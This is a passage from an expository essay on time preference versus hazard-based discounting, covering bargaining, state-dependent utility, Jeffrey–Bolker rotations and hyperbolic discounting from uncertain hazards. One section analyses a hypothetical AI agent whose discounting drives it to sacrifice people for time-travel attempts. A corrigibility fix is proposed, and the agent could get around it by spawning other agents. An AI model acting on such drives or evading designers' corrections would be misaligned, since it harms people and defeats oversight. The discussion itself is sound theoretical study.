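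Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, also cover people who are both impatient and afraid of a collapse. Let the talks break down at a rate h, let Anna and Ben have the same rate of time preference ρ, and let the gap between offers become very short. The result is then the same as if Anna's breakdown payoff were

0.2 × h/(h + ρ).

She gets what she would expect from never agreeing to anything, which is the payoff of 0.2 multiplied by a weight that allows for the wait until the talks collapse, plus half of the remaining surplus. Her share is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × h/(h + ρ). If risk (h) and time preference (ρ) each make up half of the total rate, she gets 0.55. Her share thus shows how the total rate splits between risk and time preference, whereas the price of a slightly safer life shows little about that split.

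A difference in patience between two bargainers affects how they split the gains. If Anna's rate of time preference is 5%, Ben's is 10%, and there is no risk of collapse, Anna gets two thirds because she is more patient. The risk of collapse is the same for both of them, since a collapse ends the talks for both. Neither can gain from having a lower risk unless they disagree about how likely a collapse is.

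### Adding utility to the past

The impatient agent's discount factor, applied to the past, gives earlier years more weight. A unit of utility gets a weight of 1.05 if it came last year, 1.67 if it came ten years ago, and about 1.2 billion if it came 408 years ago.

These weights are usually harmless, because nothing an agent does now can change the past. But the researcher Carl Shulman argued against time preference on the grounds that an artificial agent that discounted the future by 5% a year would have an almost unlimited incentive to spend everything it had on trying to change the past through time travel, perhaps by hunting for wormholes. A 2008 version of the argument uses the example of the philosopher Giordano Bruno, who was burned at the stake 408 years earlier. An agent with this rate should be willing to let more than a billion people burn in 2008 to save him.

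If an impatient agent keeps to its plans, time consistency requires it to give weight to past years, at least back to the year it started operating, so its discount function can't cover only the future. Suppose the agent starts in year 0. At that point a unit in year 10 has a weight of 0.599 and a unit in year 50 has a weight of 0.077, so it considers the earlier unit 7.8 times as valuable. If it finds in year 50 that it can add a unit to either year, it would choose year 10 under its original plan. If it now gave year 10 no weight, it would be abandoning that plan without any unexpected news.

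A later version of the argument uses this point, with an agent that discounts at 10% a year and puts the chance of time travel at 0.1%. For simplicity, we can treat that as the chance that a search would succeed. After about 66 years, a unit of utility in the current year has less than 0.1% of the weight of a unit in the starting year. From then on, the agent does better by searching for a way back than by producing utility where it is. The impatient agent, which discounts at 5%, gets there after about 135 years.

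Making time travel less likely only postpones the impatient agent's search, by about 45 years for each further tenfold reduction in the chance. A better objection is that the agent should consider how much its own search would raise the chance of success, which may be far less than the chance that time travel is possible. But if that contribution is above zero and doesn't keep shrinking, exponential weights will eventually make up for its small size.

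The same version includes a fix that relies on corrigibility. Here, corrigibility means the designers can change the agent's utility function and compensate it in utility for any loss, so that it has no reason to resist. The designers would regularly reset the weights on the past to zero, or make them shrink with distance into the past, as they do into the future. This overrides the plan that a time-consistent agent would otherwise follow.

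Even with the repair, the agent still cares more about the present than about later years, so it could build other agents to discover time travel later and bring resources back to the present. Capping the utility of any one moment would limit the gain from this.

The doubtful agent has no such incentive. If it reaches year 50, it has also reached year 10, so it gives a unit in either year full weight. The result is the same from the standpoint of year 0. The agent must survive to year 50 either to send a unit back to year 10 or to enjoy one in year 50, so the same 0.077 chance multiplies both options and cancels out. Its 0.599 chance of reaching year 10 doesn't matter, because in many of the futures in which it reaches year 10, disruption comes before year 50 and it never sends anything back. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because it assumed that a year's utility arrives whenever the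 agent reaches that year.

The doubtful agent might still want to visit the past for practical reasons, for instance to give an investment longer to grow, but it has no reason to prefer utility in year 10 merely because of the date. An impatient agent after the repair differs from it in the opposite direction. If past utility has no weight, the repaired agent wouldn't give up one unit now to add two units to year 10, whereas the doubtful agent would.

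### Responding to news

Suppose both agents can have 100 units now or 103 in a year. Both value units a year away at 95%, so the 103 is worth 97.85 to them and they would take the 100. Before they choose, they get convincing evidence that the hazard is only 1%. The doubtful agent now values the later option at 101.97, so it waits. The impatient agent already thought there was no hazard, so it still takes the 100.

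Bad news has the opposite effect. If the later payment is 108, it is worth 102.6 at 95%, and both agents would wait. Evidence that the hazard is really 10% lowers the doubtful agent's figure to 97.2, so it takes the earlier 100. The impatient agent still waits, because it gives disruption a probability of exactly zero, which Bayesian updating never changes.

Real people with a time preference are unlikely to be that certain, and this limits what we can learn from bad news. Since the hazard rate and the rate of time preference add up, news that adds five percentage points to the hazard rate adds five points to the discount rate of anyone who believes it, whether their time preference is zero or 4%. Good news is more useful, because if someone learns that a danger has gone completely and still discounts later utility, the remaining discount can't come from that danger.

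The two agents would also pay different amounts to know whether disruption is coming. Suppose the hazard is again 5% and the choice is between 100 now and 104 in a year, so both agents take the 100. A perfect forecaster then offers to say whether disruption will come during the year. There is a 95% chance that the forecast is for no disruption, in which case the doubtful agent can wait for the 104. Otherwise, it can take the 100 at once. Its expected utility is 0.95 × 104 + 0.05 × 100 = 103.8 with the forecast and 100 without it, so it would pay up to 3.8 units for the forecast. The impatient agent thinks it already knows the answer, so it would pay nothing.

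News can also affect one payment but not another. Suppose two companies each promise 103 units on the same date, and a bank then guarantees one of the promises. If an agent discounts because it doubts the companies, it will now value the guaranteed payment more. Time preference depends only on the date, so an impatient agent that already trusted both companies will still value the two payments equally.

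Large changes in mortality ought to provide this kind of evidence for whole populations. Bommier gives the examples of Sweden, where life expectancy at birth rose from about 35 years in 1800 to 80 in 2000, and Zimbabwe, where it fell from 60 in the late 1980s to 37 in 2003, during the HIV epidemic. If the hazard rate were the same at every age, which it isn't, it would be one divided by life expectancy, and Zimbabwe's would have risen from about 1.7% to 2.7% a year. In Yaari's model this adds only one percentage point to the discount rate, which would be hard to detect when measured rates range from 9% to 60%.

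In 2007 Bommier wrote that nobody had yet tested Yaari's model by comparing people who face different mortality. Experimenters can vary the hazard much more widely and clearly, for instance by telling people the chance that a game will end after each round.

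## Can choices alone settle what an agent believes and what it wants?

The safety device and the annuity separate impatience from doubt only if the observer knows something about the agent's beliefs, such as how much safer the agent expects to be with the device. More generally, an agent may value the same outcome more in one state of the world than in another, which decision theorists call state-dependent utility. If utilities can vary in this way, an observer who has only a record of the agent's choices can't determine its beliefs and utilities, because many different combinations of the two fit the same choices.

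### Trading probability for utility

Let p(s) be the agent's probability for state s, and let uₛ(x) be its utility for getting x in that state. A bet f pays f(s) in state s. Now pick any other probabilities q(s), all above zero, and define new utilities vₛ(x) = [p(s)/q(s)] uₛ(x). Then

Σ p(s)uₛ(f(s)) = Σ q(s) [p(s)/q(s)] uₛ(f(s)) = Σ q(s)vₛ(f(s)).

Every bet has the same expected utility as before, so the agent makes all the same choices.

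Suppose a woman is betting on tomorrow's weather and never minds if the payoffs for rain and dry weather are swapped. For example, she is as happy with £60 for rain and £30 for dry weather as with the reverse. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) uses a similar example to show that such choices fit two explanations equally well. The more natural one is that she thinks rain has a 50% chance and values money equally in either weather. The other is that she puts the chance of rain at one third and finds money twice as valuable when it rains. To see how the second works, let a pound be worth 1.5 units of utility in rain and 0.75 in dry weather. The first bet is worth ⅓ × 90 + ⅔ × 22.5 = 45 units, and the reverse is worth ⅓ × 45 + ⅔ × 45, which is also 45.

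Baccelli also describes a version from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in which the states are exchange rates. Suppose a euro will buy either one dollar or two, and an agent betting for dollars doesn't mind which state it bets on. If we assume that a dollar is equally valuable in both states, the agent must think the two states are equally likely. If we assume instead that a euro is equally valuable in both, the agent must think the two-dollar state is twice as likely as the one-dollar state. The agent's apparent beliefs therefore depend on the currency in which we describe its winnings.

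The same step turns a doubtful agent into an impatient one. With u₀ for this year's utility and u₁ for next year's, the doubtful agent's expected utility is 0.95(u₀ + u₁) + 0.05u₀, which equals u₀ + 0.95u₁. Suppose we lower the chance of disruption from 5% to 1% and multiply next year's utility by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The new sum, 0.99(u₀ + 0.96u₁) + 0.01u₀, is still u₀ + 0.95u₁. We don't adjust u₀, because the agent has to choose it before learning whether disruption will come. Lowering the chance to zero in the same way gives the impatient agent, and any chance between zero and 5% gives another split between hazard and time preference that fits the same choices.

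### Unique probabilities by assumption

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the best-known foundation for expected utility, claimed to derive a single set of probabilities from an agent's choices. To test whether an agent considers two events equally likely, he offers a good prize on one and a worse prize on the other, then swaps the prizes. If the agent doesn't care about the swap, it must consider the events equally likely. One of his axioms requires the answer to be the same whichever two prizes we use. Another requires the agent to rank the prizes in the same order in every state.

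The woman betting on the weather satisfies both axioms, even if money is worth twice as much to her in the rain. She still prefers more money to less, and her attitude to risk is the same in both kinds of weather. The axioms rule out some forms of state-dependent utility but allow the scale of utility to differ between states. Savage's uniqueness result depends on the further assumption that the scale is the same in every state. The economist Edi Karni has stressed that this assumption is a convention with no consequences for behaviour.

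Anscombe and Aumann (1963) made the same assumption in a simpler setting, where prizes can be lotteries with known odds. Under this assumption, an agent that is indifferent between £100 if it rains and a known 30% chance of £100 must put the chance of rain at 30%. But if money is worth twice as much to the agent when it rains, the same indifference means it puts the chance at only about 18%. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that assuming state independence involves a "substantial loss of generality", and adds that restricting a theory for the sake of elegance is "not good scholarship".

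The assumption that money is equally valuable in every state is weakest when one of the states is death or extinction. Suppose we offer the doubtful agent a choice between £1 million if disruption comes this year and £1 if it doesn't. It takes the £1, because it could never spend the million. Under the assumption, we have to conclude that the agent puts the chance of disruption below one in a million. A larger prize would make the estimate even lower. We would treat the doubtful agent as certain of the future and attribute all of its discounting to impatience.

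Giving the agent utility in advance doesn't solve this. We could give it some now and ask for a larger amount back in a year if there has been no disruption, but the impatient agent would agree to exactly the same terms.

Ramsey tried to avoid the problem by starting from an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself, so that a prize should be equally good whether or not the event happens. Baccelli replies that choices alone can't show that an event is neutral in this sense. Even if they could, the method couldn't directly measure beliefs about disruption, because the agent cares a great deal about disruption.

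### Asking about hypothetical odds

We could instead ask the agent what it would choose if the odds were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds an axiom requiring the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with those it would have under some hypothetical probability distribution over the states. Roughly, we ask the woman what she would choose if rain had a 50% chance, work out from her answers what money is worth to her in each state, and use those values to find the probabilities behind her real bets.

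This works well for our two agents. If we ask them to suppose that disruption is impossible, only the impatient one will still discount next year's utility.

*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 axioms don't guarantee unique beliefs, because they rely on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical distribution, but that a different system by Karni and Schmeidler does. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that system. It assumes that the agent can also rank lotteries whose prizes combine an outcome with a state, such as "£100 and rain", and that these rankings agree with the agent's ordinary rankings within each state.

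Nobody can give out rain as a prize, so we have to rely on what the agent says it would prefer. That is reasonable with people, but it is no longer an inference from choices alone.

### Letting the agent change the odds

The economist Jacques Drèze wanted to use only choices that people could really face. In his 1958 PhD thesis, he proposed looking at agents that can affect how likely the states are. He later illustrated the idea with a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm builds. The storm may miss him, do minor damage to his boat or bring down the mast. His bets on these three states can't separate his beliefs from his utilities. But he can also take on a volunteer crew, which makes losing the mast less likely.

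Suppose a storm is certain, and the sailor thinks he has a 40% chance of losing the mast if he sails alone and a 20% chance if he has a crew. We could try to describe him as believing that these chances are 80% and 40%, and as caring half as much about money after losing the mast. The chance of minor damage would then have to fall from 60% to 20% if he sails alone, and from 80% to 60% if he has a crew. To keep his choices the same, we would have to triple the value of money after minor damage if he is alone, but multiply it by only 1⅓ if he has a crew. If the crew makes no difference to what money is worth to him, this description fails, and so does every other description except the original.

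In general, this method needs as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states, meaning that no list is a sum of multiples of the others. With three states, the crew alone is not enough, because it leaves the chance of a storm unchanged. So Drèze also lets the sailor wait for the next day's weather forecast, which changes that chance. Together, the crew and the forecast determine the sailor's beliefs and utilities.

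An agent can influence every state and still fail this condition. In a survey with Aldo Rustichini, Drèze claimed that beliefs are unique exactly when the agent believes it can influence the probability of every state. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives a counterexample with three states. The agent can change all three probabilities, but the first and third are always equal. We can halve the first probability, raise the third by half, and adjust the utilities to match. The probabilities still sum to 1, and the agent's choices stay the same. The same problem would arise if an agent could reduce two dangers only by a single measure that always left them equally likely.

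Baccelli adds that the method assumes the scale of utility in a state doesn't depend on which bet the agent has taken. Otherwise the original problem returns for each bet. He also argues that beliefs can sometimes be identified even if the agent can't influence events, contrary to the common view. Some agents judge each bet by whichever of several probability distributions is worst for that bet, instead of maximising expected utility. The distribution they use therefore changes from bet to bet, which can provide the variation that Drèze gets from actions. But this doesn't help with the doubtful agent, which maximises expected utility.

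Death is a difficult case for all of these methods. Karni's approach uses bets that leave the agent equally well off in every state, but Drèze notes that such bets are unlikely to exist for life insurance and risky jobs. No payout to a person's family is likely to make that person as well off dead as alive. Drèze therefore uses pairs of bets whose *difference* in utility is the same in every state. For example, an extra £50,000 for someone's family if they die might matter as much to them as an extra £10,000 for themselves if they live.

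After extinction, every payment is worth nothing, so there is no such difference to find, and we learn less from the safety device than we did from the sailor's crew. Suppose we see an agent give next year's utility a weight of 0.95 without the device and 0.96 with it. It may have no time preference and think that the device raises its chance of survival from 95% to 96%. Or it may multiply next year's utility by 0.98 out of time preference and think that the device raises that chance from 96.9% to 98.0%. We can learn only the ratio of the two chances from its choices. To separate its beliefs from its time preference, we need an outside fact about what it believes, such as that it expects the device to remove the danger completely.

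### Estimating a discount factor from behaviour

Economists who estimate discount factors from real decisions have a similar problem even before they try to separate taste from risk. They see what people do, but not how good or bad each action is for them at the time.

Suppose a driver will spend at most 15 hours looking after her car this year to avoid 20 hours of dealing with breakdowns next year. If an hour is equally unpleasant in both years, her discount factor appears to be 0.75. But she may find starting the job so tedious that it feels like four extra hours. Then her discount factor is 0.95, since 0.95 × 20 − 4 = 15. If starting bothers her more than that, she could prefer later utility to present utility.

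The general argument is short. In a typical model, the value of taking action a in situation x is

v(a, x) = u(a, x) + γ × (expected value of what follows).

At best, we can learn from observed choices how the values v differ between actions. For any discount factor γ, we can compute the last term and then choose u(a, x) so that the sum matches those differences. Even if we set γ to zero, so that the agent gives the future no weight, we can explain careful planning by assuming that the agent enjoys planning.

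A change that affects the future but not the present will settle this, while more data from the same situation won't. Suppose a second driver has the same tastes and the same job to do, but her car is older, so the work will save her 40 hours next year. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a start-up cost of four hours, she will spend up to 34 hours on it. With a factor of 0.75 and no start-up cost, she will spend up to 30. The comparison depends on the assumption that the two drivers find the work equally unpleasant, which an economist can't check from their choices.

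Even a perfect estimate of 0.95 would not separate time preference from risk, since the driver may simply think there is a 5% chance that someone will steal the car before next year.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's version

A different kind of freedom appears in the theory of expected utility that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised and the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized. Broome (1990) explains the theory in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. The agent ranks propositions, such as "I have a swim with friends", and the theory does not separate states from prizes. We can think of the ranking as showing how glad the agent would be to learn that each proposition is true.

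Let P(A) be the probability of a proposition A, and V(A) its utility, averaged over all the ways in which it might be true. Define Q(A) = P(A)V(A). If A and B can't both be true, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) and Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B).

In 2009, the researcher Vladimir Nesov put probability and utility on an equal footing by writing utility, V, as the ratio Q/P, where P is probability and Q is a quantity he tentatively called "shouldness". P and Q are both measures, which means that they assign sizes to events and that the sizes of non-overlapping events add up. If every utility is positive, we can rescale Q so that it adds up to 1. It then behaves exactly like a probability distribution and responds to new evidence by the same rule. We can even use Q as the probability and −1/V as the utility without changing the agent's preferences.

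Swapping is an extreme case. We can replace P and Q by any mixtures

P′ = cQ + dP and Q′ = aQ + bP,

as long as ad − bc is positive, every possible event keeps a positive probability, and the probabilities still add up to 1. The new utility is V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d). If we compare two propositions, A and B, we find that

V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc)[V(A) − V(B)] / {[cV(A) + d][cV(B) + d]}.

Both terms in the curly brackets are positive, because cV + d is the ratio of an event's new probability to its old one. The difference in utility therefore keeps its sign, so the ranking stays the same.

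The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested a geometric picture of this. We draw each event as an arrow from a single point, with its probability as the horizontal distance, Q as the vertical distance, and its utility as the slope. To combine two events that can't happen together, we join their arrows end to end. If we rotate the whole picture, the arrows keep their order as long as none of them passes the vertical. This is called a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation.

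Suppose an agent has to take a left path or a right path, and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds it is in. In the left world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the right world, the right path leads to a nice village and the left path to a swamp. To begin with, the agent gives each combination of path and world a probability of 25%. This is what happens when we rotate the picture anticlockwise by 30° and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

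| Path taken and world | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, left world (city) | 25% | 1 | 10.6% | 3.73 |
| Left path, right world (swamp) | 25% | −0.5 | 32.2% | 0.06 |
| Right path, left world (bandits) | 25% | −1 | 39.4% | −0.27 |
| Right path, right world (village) | 25% | 0.5 | 17.8% | 1.51 |

Before the rotation, the left path has an expected utility of 0.25 and the right path −0.25. Afterwards, they have 0.97 and 0.29, so the agent still goes left. But its beliefs now look very odd, because the agent treats taking the left path as evidence that it is in the right world, with a probability of about 75%. The city has become less likely, but its much higher utility makes up for this.

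This freedom is much narrower than with state-dependent utility, where we could multiply each state's probability by a different number of our choice. Here, the multiplier cV + d depends only on how good the event is, so the probabilities of two equally good events must change by the same proportion. If the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, Broome shows that there is no freedom at all, because cV + d can stay positive for every V only if c is zero.

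The two kinds of freedom have different causes. Savage's theory leaves the scale of utility in each state open because any bet that compares a prize in the rain with the same prize in dry weather also depends on how likely rain is. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory leaves some freedom because it requires fewer preferences. Broome explains that Savage's agent has to rank gambles it may think are causally impossible, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions about the world as it believes the world to be.

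A Jeffrey–Bolker rotation can't turn the doubtful agent into the impatient agent. The doubtful agent would be sorry to learn that disruption is coming, so its ranking includes "disruption comes this year". Every rotation must therefore give that proposition a positive probability, whereas the impatient agent gives it zero. A rotation also can't turn a high hazard rate into a low one with more time preference, because if c isn't zero, the new utility of a whole life is a ratio and no longer adds up year by year.

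### Is it only a trick?

Some readers think these arguments show very little, because we can take any ranking, write down numbers that produce it, split each number into a ratio, and call the denominator "probability". Other ratios will give the same ranking, but we had no reason to call the denominator "probability" in the first place.

The word isn't completely arbitrary, because P adds up over separate events and changes in the standard way when the agent gets new evidence. But the rotated P′ does so too, so these properties can't tell us which measure contains the agent's real beliefs. Another reply comes from finance, where traders price contracts with "risk-neutral" probabilities. These give extra weight to states in which money is scarce and therefore more valuable. They aren't anyone's forecast, yet traders calculate with them every day just as they would with ordinary probabilities.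 (The extra weight depends on the state, so this is closer to the rain example than to a rotation.)

A more specific complaint is that the rotated agent treats its choice of path as evidence about a world that the choice can't affect. Defenders of the rotation accept that this is peculiar but reply that it follows from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms. But we could reasonably also require that the choice of path carry no information about the world. In this example, only c = 0 meets that requirement, which makes the probabilities unique. Savage's theory already includes a similar requirement, since the probabilities of its states can't depend on what the agent does.

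The physicist E. T. Jaynes defined probability before utility. He argued, without mentioning what anyone wants, that coherent degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability. On this view, the doubtful agent's 5% is a fact about how it reasons from evidence, even if no bet could reveal it. Someone who starts from the agent's preferences can reply that once those are fixed, its probabilities have to fit them, and evidence can't justify a probability that doesn't. This is true, but only of an agent whose preferences are already complete. Most people have to work out how likely things are before they know which plan they prefer.

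Jaynes's approach lets us use evidence other than choices. If we know that the doubtful agent has read the mortality tables, remembers them and uses them whenever someone asks about its chances, we have good reason to say that it expects a 5% risk, even though its savings would fit an impatient agent just as well. Choices alone still can't settle what an agent believes, because many coherent sets of beliefs fit the same choices.

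## What happens when the chance of disruption is unknown?

So far the doubtful agent has known that it faces a 5% chance of disruption every year, but few real dangers have a known probability. If an agent has to estimate its hazard rate, each year it survives is evidence that the rate is low. This makes its discount rate fall with delay, much as people's rates seem to. Economists often treat a falling rate as a sign that someone will later abandon their plans, but that depends on whether the rate comes from the person's preferences or their beliefs.

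### Strotz's theorem

Strotz asked which discount functions let an agent keep to its plans when the future is certain. He considered functions that depend only on the delay, so that a two-year wait gets the same weight whenever it begins. The proof here follows Halevy's version.

Suppose an agent with discount function D is deciding how to eat a cake over time. As in the earlier cake example, its best plan equalises the weighted utility of a little more cake at every date. When it plans at time 0, it therefore makes

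D(s)u′(c(s))

equal for all dates s. If it plans again at a later time t, date s is only s − t away, so it makes

D(s − t)u′(c(s))

equal for all the remaining dates. A consistent agent chooses the same c(s) both times. Dividing one expression by the other then shows that D(s)/D(s − t) has the same value for every s. When s = t, that value is D(t)/D(0), which is just D(t). Writing τ for s − t gives

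D(t + τ) = D(t)D(τ).

If γ is the weight for one year, the weight for two years must therefore be γ², and the weight for six months must be √γ. The same reasoning determines D for every fraction of a year, and if D has no jumps, it determines D everywhere. The only solution is D(t) = γᵗ. Conversely, every exponential function passes the test, as the impatient agent's did.

If the discount rate were constant, the weight at twelve years would equal the weight at two years multiplied by the weight at ten. The hyperbolic function 1/(1 + 0.1t) fails this test. Its weights are 0.833 at two years, 0.5 at ten and 0.455 at twelve, but 0.833 × 0.5 is only 0.417.

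### Why beliefs escape the restriction

Now add the possibility of disruption. Let a(τ) be the weight that the agent gives, out of taste alone, to utility that is certain to come after a delay of τ. At time 0 the agent's full weight on date s is S(s)a(s). If it reaches time t and updates on its survival, the weight becomes

[S(s)/S(t)] a(s − t).

Halevy repeats Strotz's argument with these weights. Dividing the weight at time 0 by the weight at time t cancels S(s) and leaves S(t)a(s)/a(s − t). Consistency requires this ratio to be the same for every s. Since S(t) doesn't depend on s, the condition restricts only a, which must be exponential as before, and the survival curve can have any shape.

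An agent's beliefs about disruption don't make its preferences inconsistent over time, because it has to rescale those beliefs as time passes. At year ten, its chance of reaching year twelve is S(12)/S(10), the same ratio it used to compare those years at the start. The agent doesn't rescale a taste for early utility that depends on the delay. At year ten, it gives year twelve the weight a(2), whereas its original comparison used a(12)/a(10). These are equal for all dates only if a is exponential.

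An agent whose tastes were rescaled too would be consistent. On reaching year ten, it would have to give year twelve the weight a(12)/a(10), so its impatience would depend on how long ago it made its first plan. Its attitude to a two-year wait would change with the calendar for no further reason, whereas the agent that updates on its survival changes its attitude because it has new evidence.

### Averaging over hazard rates

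Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, notes that people's short-term preferences look like a response to a hazard rate that falls with delay. In his model, the hazard rate is constant, but the agent doesn't know what it is.

Let λ be a possible value of the hazard rate, and suppose that the agent's prior over λ is exponential with mean k, so that its density is (1/k)exp(−λ/k). Low hazards are then more likely than high ones, but the prior rules nothing out. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−λt). Averaging over the prior gives

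S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. An agent with no time preference at all will use it if its uncertainty takes this form.

The expected hazard follows from Bayes' rule. Survival to time t multiplies the prior density at λ by exp(−λt), so the new density is proportional to exp(−λ(1/k + t)). This is another exponential distribution, and its mean is

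k/(1 + kt).

Suppose 10,000 agents have hazard rates spread out in this way, with a mean of 0.1 a year. About 5,000 of them survive ten years. If every agent had a hazard rate of exactly 0.1, only about 3,700 would. The average hazard rate among the survivors is 0.05. No agent's own rate has changed, but disruption has removed a larger share of the agents with high rates. About 37% of the original agents had a rate above 0.1, compared with about 14% of the survivors.

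The exponential prior makes the curve a hyperbola, but the expected hazard falls over time under any prior that leaves some doubt about a constant rate. Differentiating the expected hazard with respect to time shows that it falls at a speed equal to the variance of the agent's current beliefs about λ, so the discount rate drops faster when the agent is more uncertain. Once the agent knows λ, it discounts exponentially. Fedus and colleagues work out the case of a uniform prior between 0 and k, where the probability of survival to time t is (1 − exp(−kt))/(kt).

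Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a more flexible family of priors, the gamma distributions, which give S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β)^α. Setting α = 1 and β = 1/k gives Sozou's case, 1/(1 + kt). They prove that the expected total of a steady stream of rewards is finite only if α is greater than 1, so it is infinite in Sozou's case. An agent with a known hazard rate of 0.1 per year expects to last ten years, but one with an exponential prior with the same mean has an infinite expected lifetime, because the prior gives so much weight to hazard rates near zero that the very long lifetimes they allow dominate the average.

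The economist Martin Weitzman used the same averaging of exponential curves in 2001 to argue for discount rates that fall over time in public investment. In *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2003) show that a group of people with different constant rates can have a falling collective rate and still keep to its plans.

### A reversal without inconsistency

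Suppose an agent with Sozou's prior and k = 0.1 a year can have 100 units of utility now or 115 in two years. It values the 115 at 115/1.2 = 95.8, so it takes the 100. If the choice is between 100 in year ten and 115 in year twelve, it values them at 100/2 = 50 and 115/2.2 = 52.3, so it plans to wait for the 115.

Suppose the agent reaches year ten. Its chance of reaching year twelve is now S(12)/S(10) = 0.4545/0.5, or about 0.909. The 115 is worth 104.5, so the agent still waits. Its expected hazard has halved to 0.05, and its chance of surviving another τ years is 1/(1 + 0.05τ).

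Now take an agent that is certain of the future but has the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + 0.1t) as a matter of taste. It makes the same choices in year 0. When it reaches year ten, however, a two-year delay still gets a weight of 0.833, so the 115 is worth 95.8 and it takes the 100. In fact it changes its mind earlier. With d years to go until the first payment, it prefers the 115 only if

115(1 + 0.1d) > 100(1.2 + 0.1d),

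which requires d to be more than 3⅓. Eight months into year six, it starts to prefer the 100, and if it could foresee this it might pay to have that option removed.

A single questionnaire in year 0 would give identical results for both agents. Halevy observes that every experiment on diminishing impatience he knew of in 2005 took place at a single point in time. Many researchers nevertheless expected the participants to reverse their choices later.

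Learning can also happen all at once. In an example from Halevy, some promises are good and others are worthless, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. Suppose one promise in ten is worthless. Someone with no time preference would take 100 now over a promise of 105 in a week, because the promise is worth only 94.5 on average. If the choice is instead between 100 in a year and 105 a week after that, the same one-in-ten risk applies to both, so they choose the 105. When the year is up and the 100 is available, they know that the promise was good, so they still choose to wait another week for the 105.

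### Impatience that keeps coming back

An agent that is uncertain about the hazard becomes more patient the longer it survives. In year 0, the learning agent refuses to wait two years for 115 instead of taking 100, but in year 10 it accepts the same terms. This kind of learning therefore can't explain short-term impatience that stays equally strong over a person's life.

The difference should be easy to see when discounting is steep. Suppose a person is offered 100 today or 110 tomorrow, every day, by the same payer, and gives k a value of 0.2 a day. On the first day, the 110 is worth 91.7 and they take the 100. After five days without disruption, the expected hazard has fallen to 0.1 and the two options are equally good. From then on they should wait. A person who still takes the 100 three weeks later, while insisting that they would wait if both payments were a month away, isn't behaving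 like Sozou's agent. (A different stranger making the offer each day would be another matter, because there would be a new hazard to learn about each time.)

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean either diminishing impatience or a change of mind about the same two dates as they approach. They illustrate the second meaning with an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April gets closer, they are inclined to put it off until the 15th.

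Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model implies the opposite. If the task hasn't gone away by late March, the expected hazard is lower, so people should be even more determined to do it on 1 April. This slightly overstates the effect. The choice between 1 April and 15 April depends on S(15 April)/S(1 April), which already accounts for what people would learn by reaching 1 April. That ratio is the same in February as in March, so their determination shouldn't change. The objection still succeeds, because learning gives them no reason to procrastinate.

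### Adding time preference and ageing

Sozou's agent has no time preference. According to Halevy, Omar Azfar added an exponential one in *Rationalizing Hyperbolic Discounting* (1999) and found that the apparent discount rate still falls while decisions remain consistent. With an exponential prior, the discount function becomes

D(t) = exp(−ρt)/(1 + kt),

and the discount rate at delay t is ρ + k/(1 + kt). If ρ is 0.02 and k is 0.1, the rate starts at 12% a year, drops to 7% after ten years and reaches 3% after ninety. It never drops below 2%, so the rate at very long delays mostly reflects taste. This would be a neat way to separate taste from risk if we knew that the hazard was constant.

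For human death it isn't, and a hazard rate that rises with age should make people's discount rates rise with delay. Halevy's answer is that people may not know how frail they are. He borrows a model from demography in which a person's hazard rate at time t is zeᵇᵗ. Here z is the person's frailty, which is fixed and unknown, and b is the rate at which ageing raises the hazard. Suppose the prior over z is exponential with mean k. The calculation is then the same as Sozou's, except that the accumulated effect of ageing,

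H(t) = (eᵇᵗ − 1)/b,

takes the place of t. The expected frailty of a survivor is k/(1 + kH(t)), and the expected hazard is eᵇᵗ times that. Ageing pushes it up, while the discovery that one is probably not so frail pushes it down. Differentiating shows that it falls whenever b is less than k.

For example, if k is 0.1 and b is 0.05, then after ten years each survivor's own hazard rate has risen by 65%, but the expected hazard rate has dropped from 0.1 to about 0.072 and continues to fall towards 0.05. Economists explain some unemployment figures in a similar way. The rate at which unemployed people find work seems to drop the longer they have been out of work, but this may be because the people who find jobs easily have already left the group.

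The condition is hard to meet for human mortality. In Milevsky's illustration of retirement, the hazard rate rises from 0.8% a year at 65 to 6.7% at 85, so b is about 0.106. With an exponential prior, a 65-year-old would need to expect an initial hazard of over 10% a year. Halevy allows any gamma prior, and the condition is then that b is less than the variance of frailty divided by its mean. A 65-year-old who correctly expects a 0.8% hazard would need a prior with a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points, more than three and a half times the mean.

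A further difficulty is that mortality tables already average over people of differing frailty, and the average hazard still rises with age. Anyone whose uncertainty about their own frailty matched its real spread in the population would therefore expect a rising hazard. Halevy cites surveys in which people estimated their chance of reaching a certain age quite accurately but overestimated their chance of living on from there to a greater age. He suggests that they expect to learn a lot about their frailty by surviving. They could equally be underestimating how dangerous old age is. Unknown hazards seem to better explain how people treat promises, where the risk may well be greatest at the start.

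### Rewards that may come early

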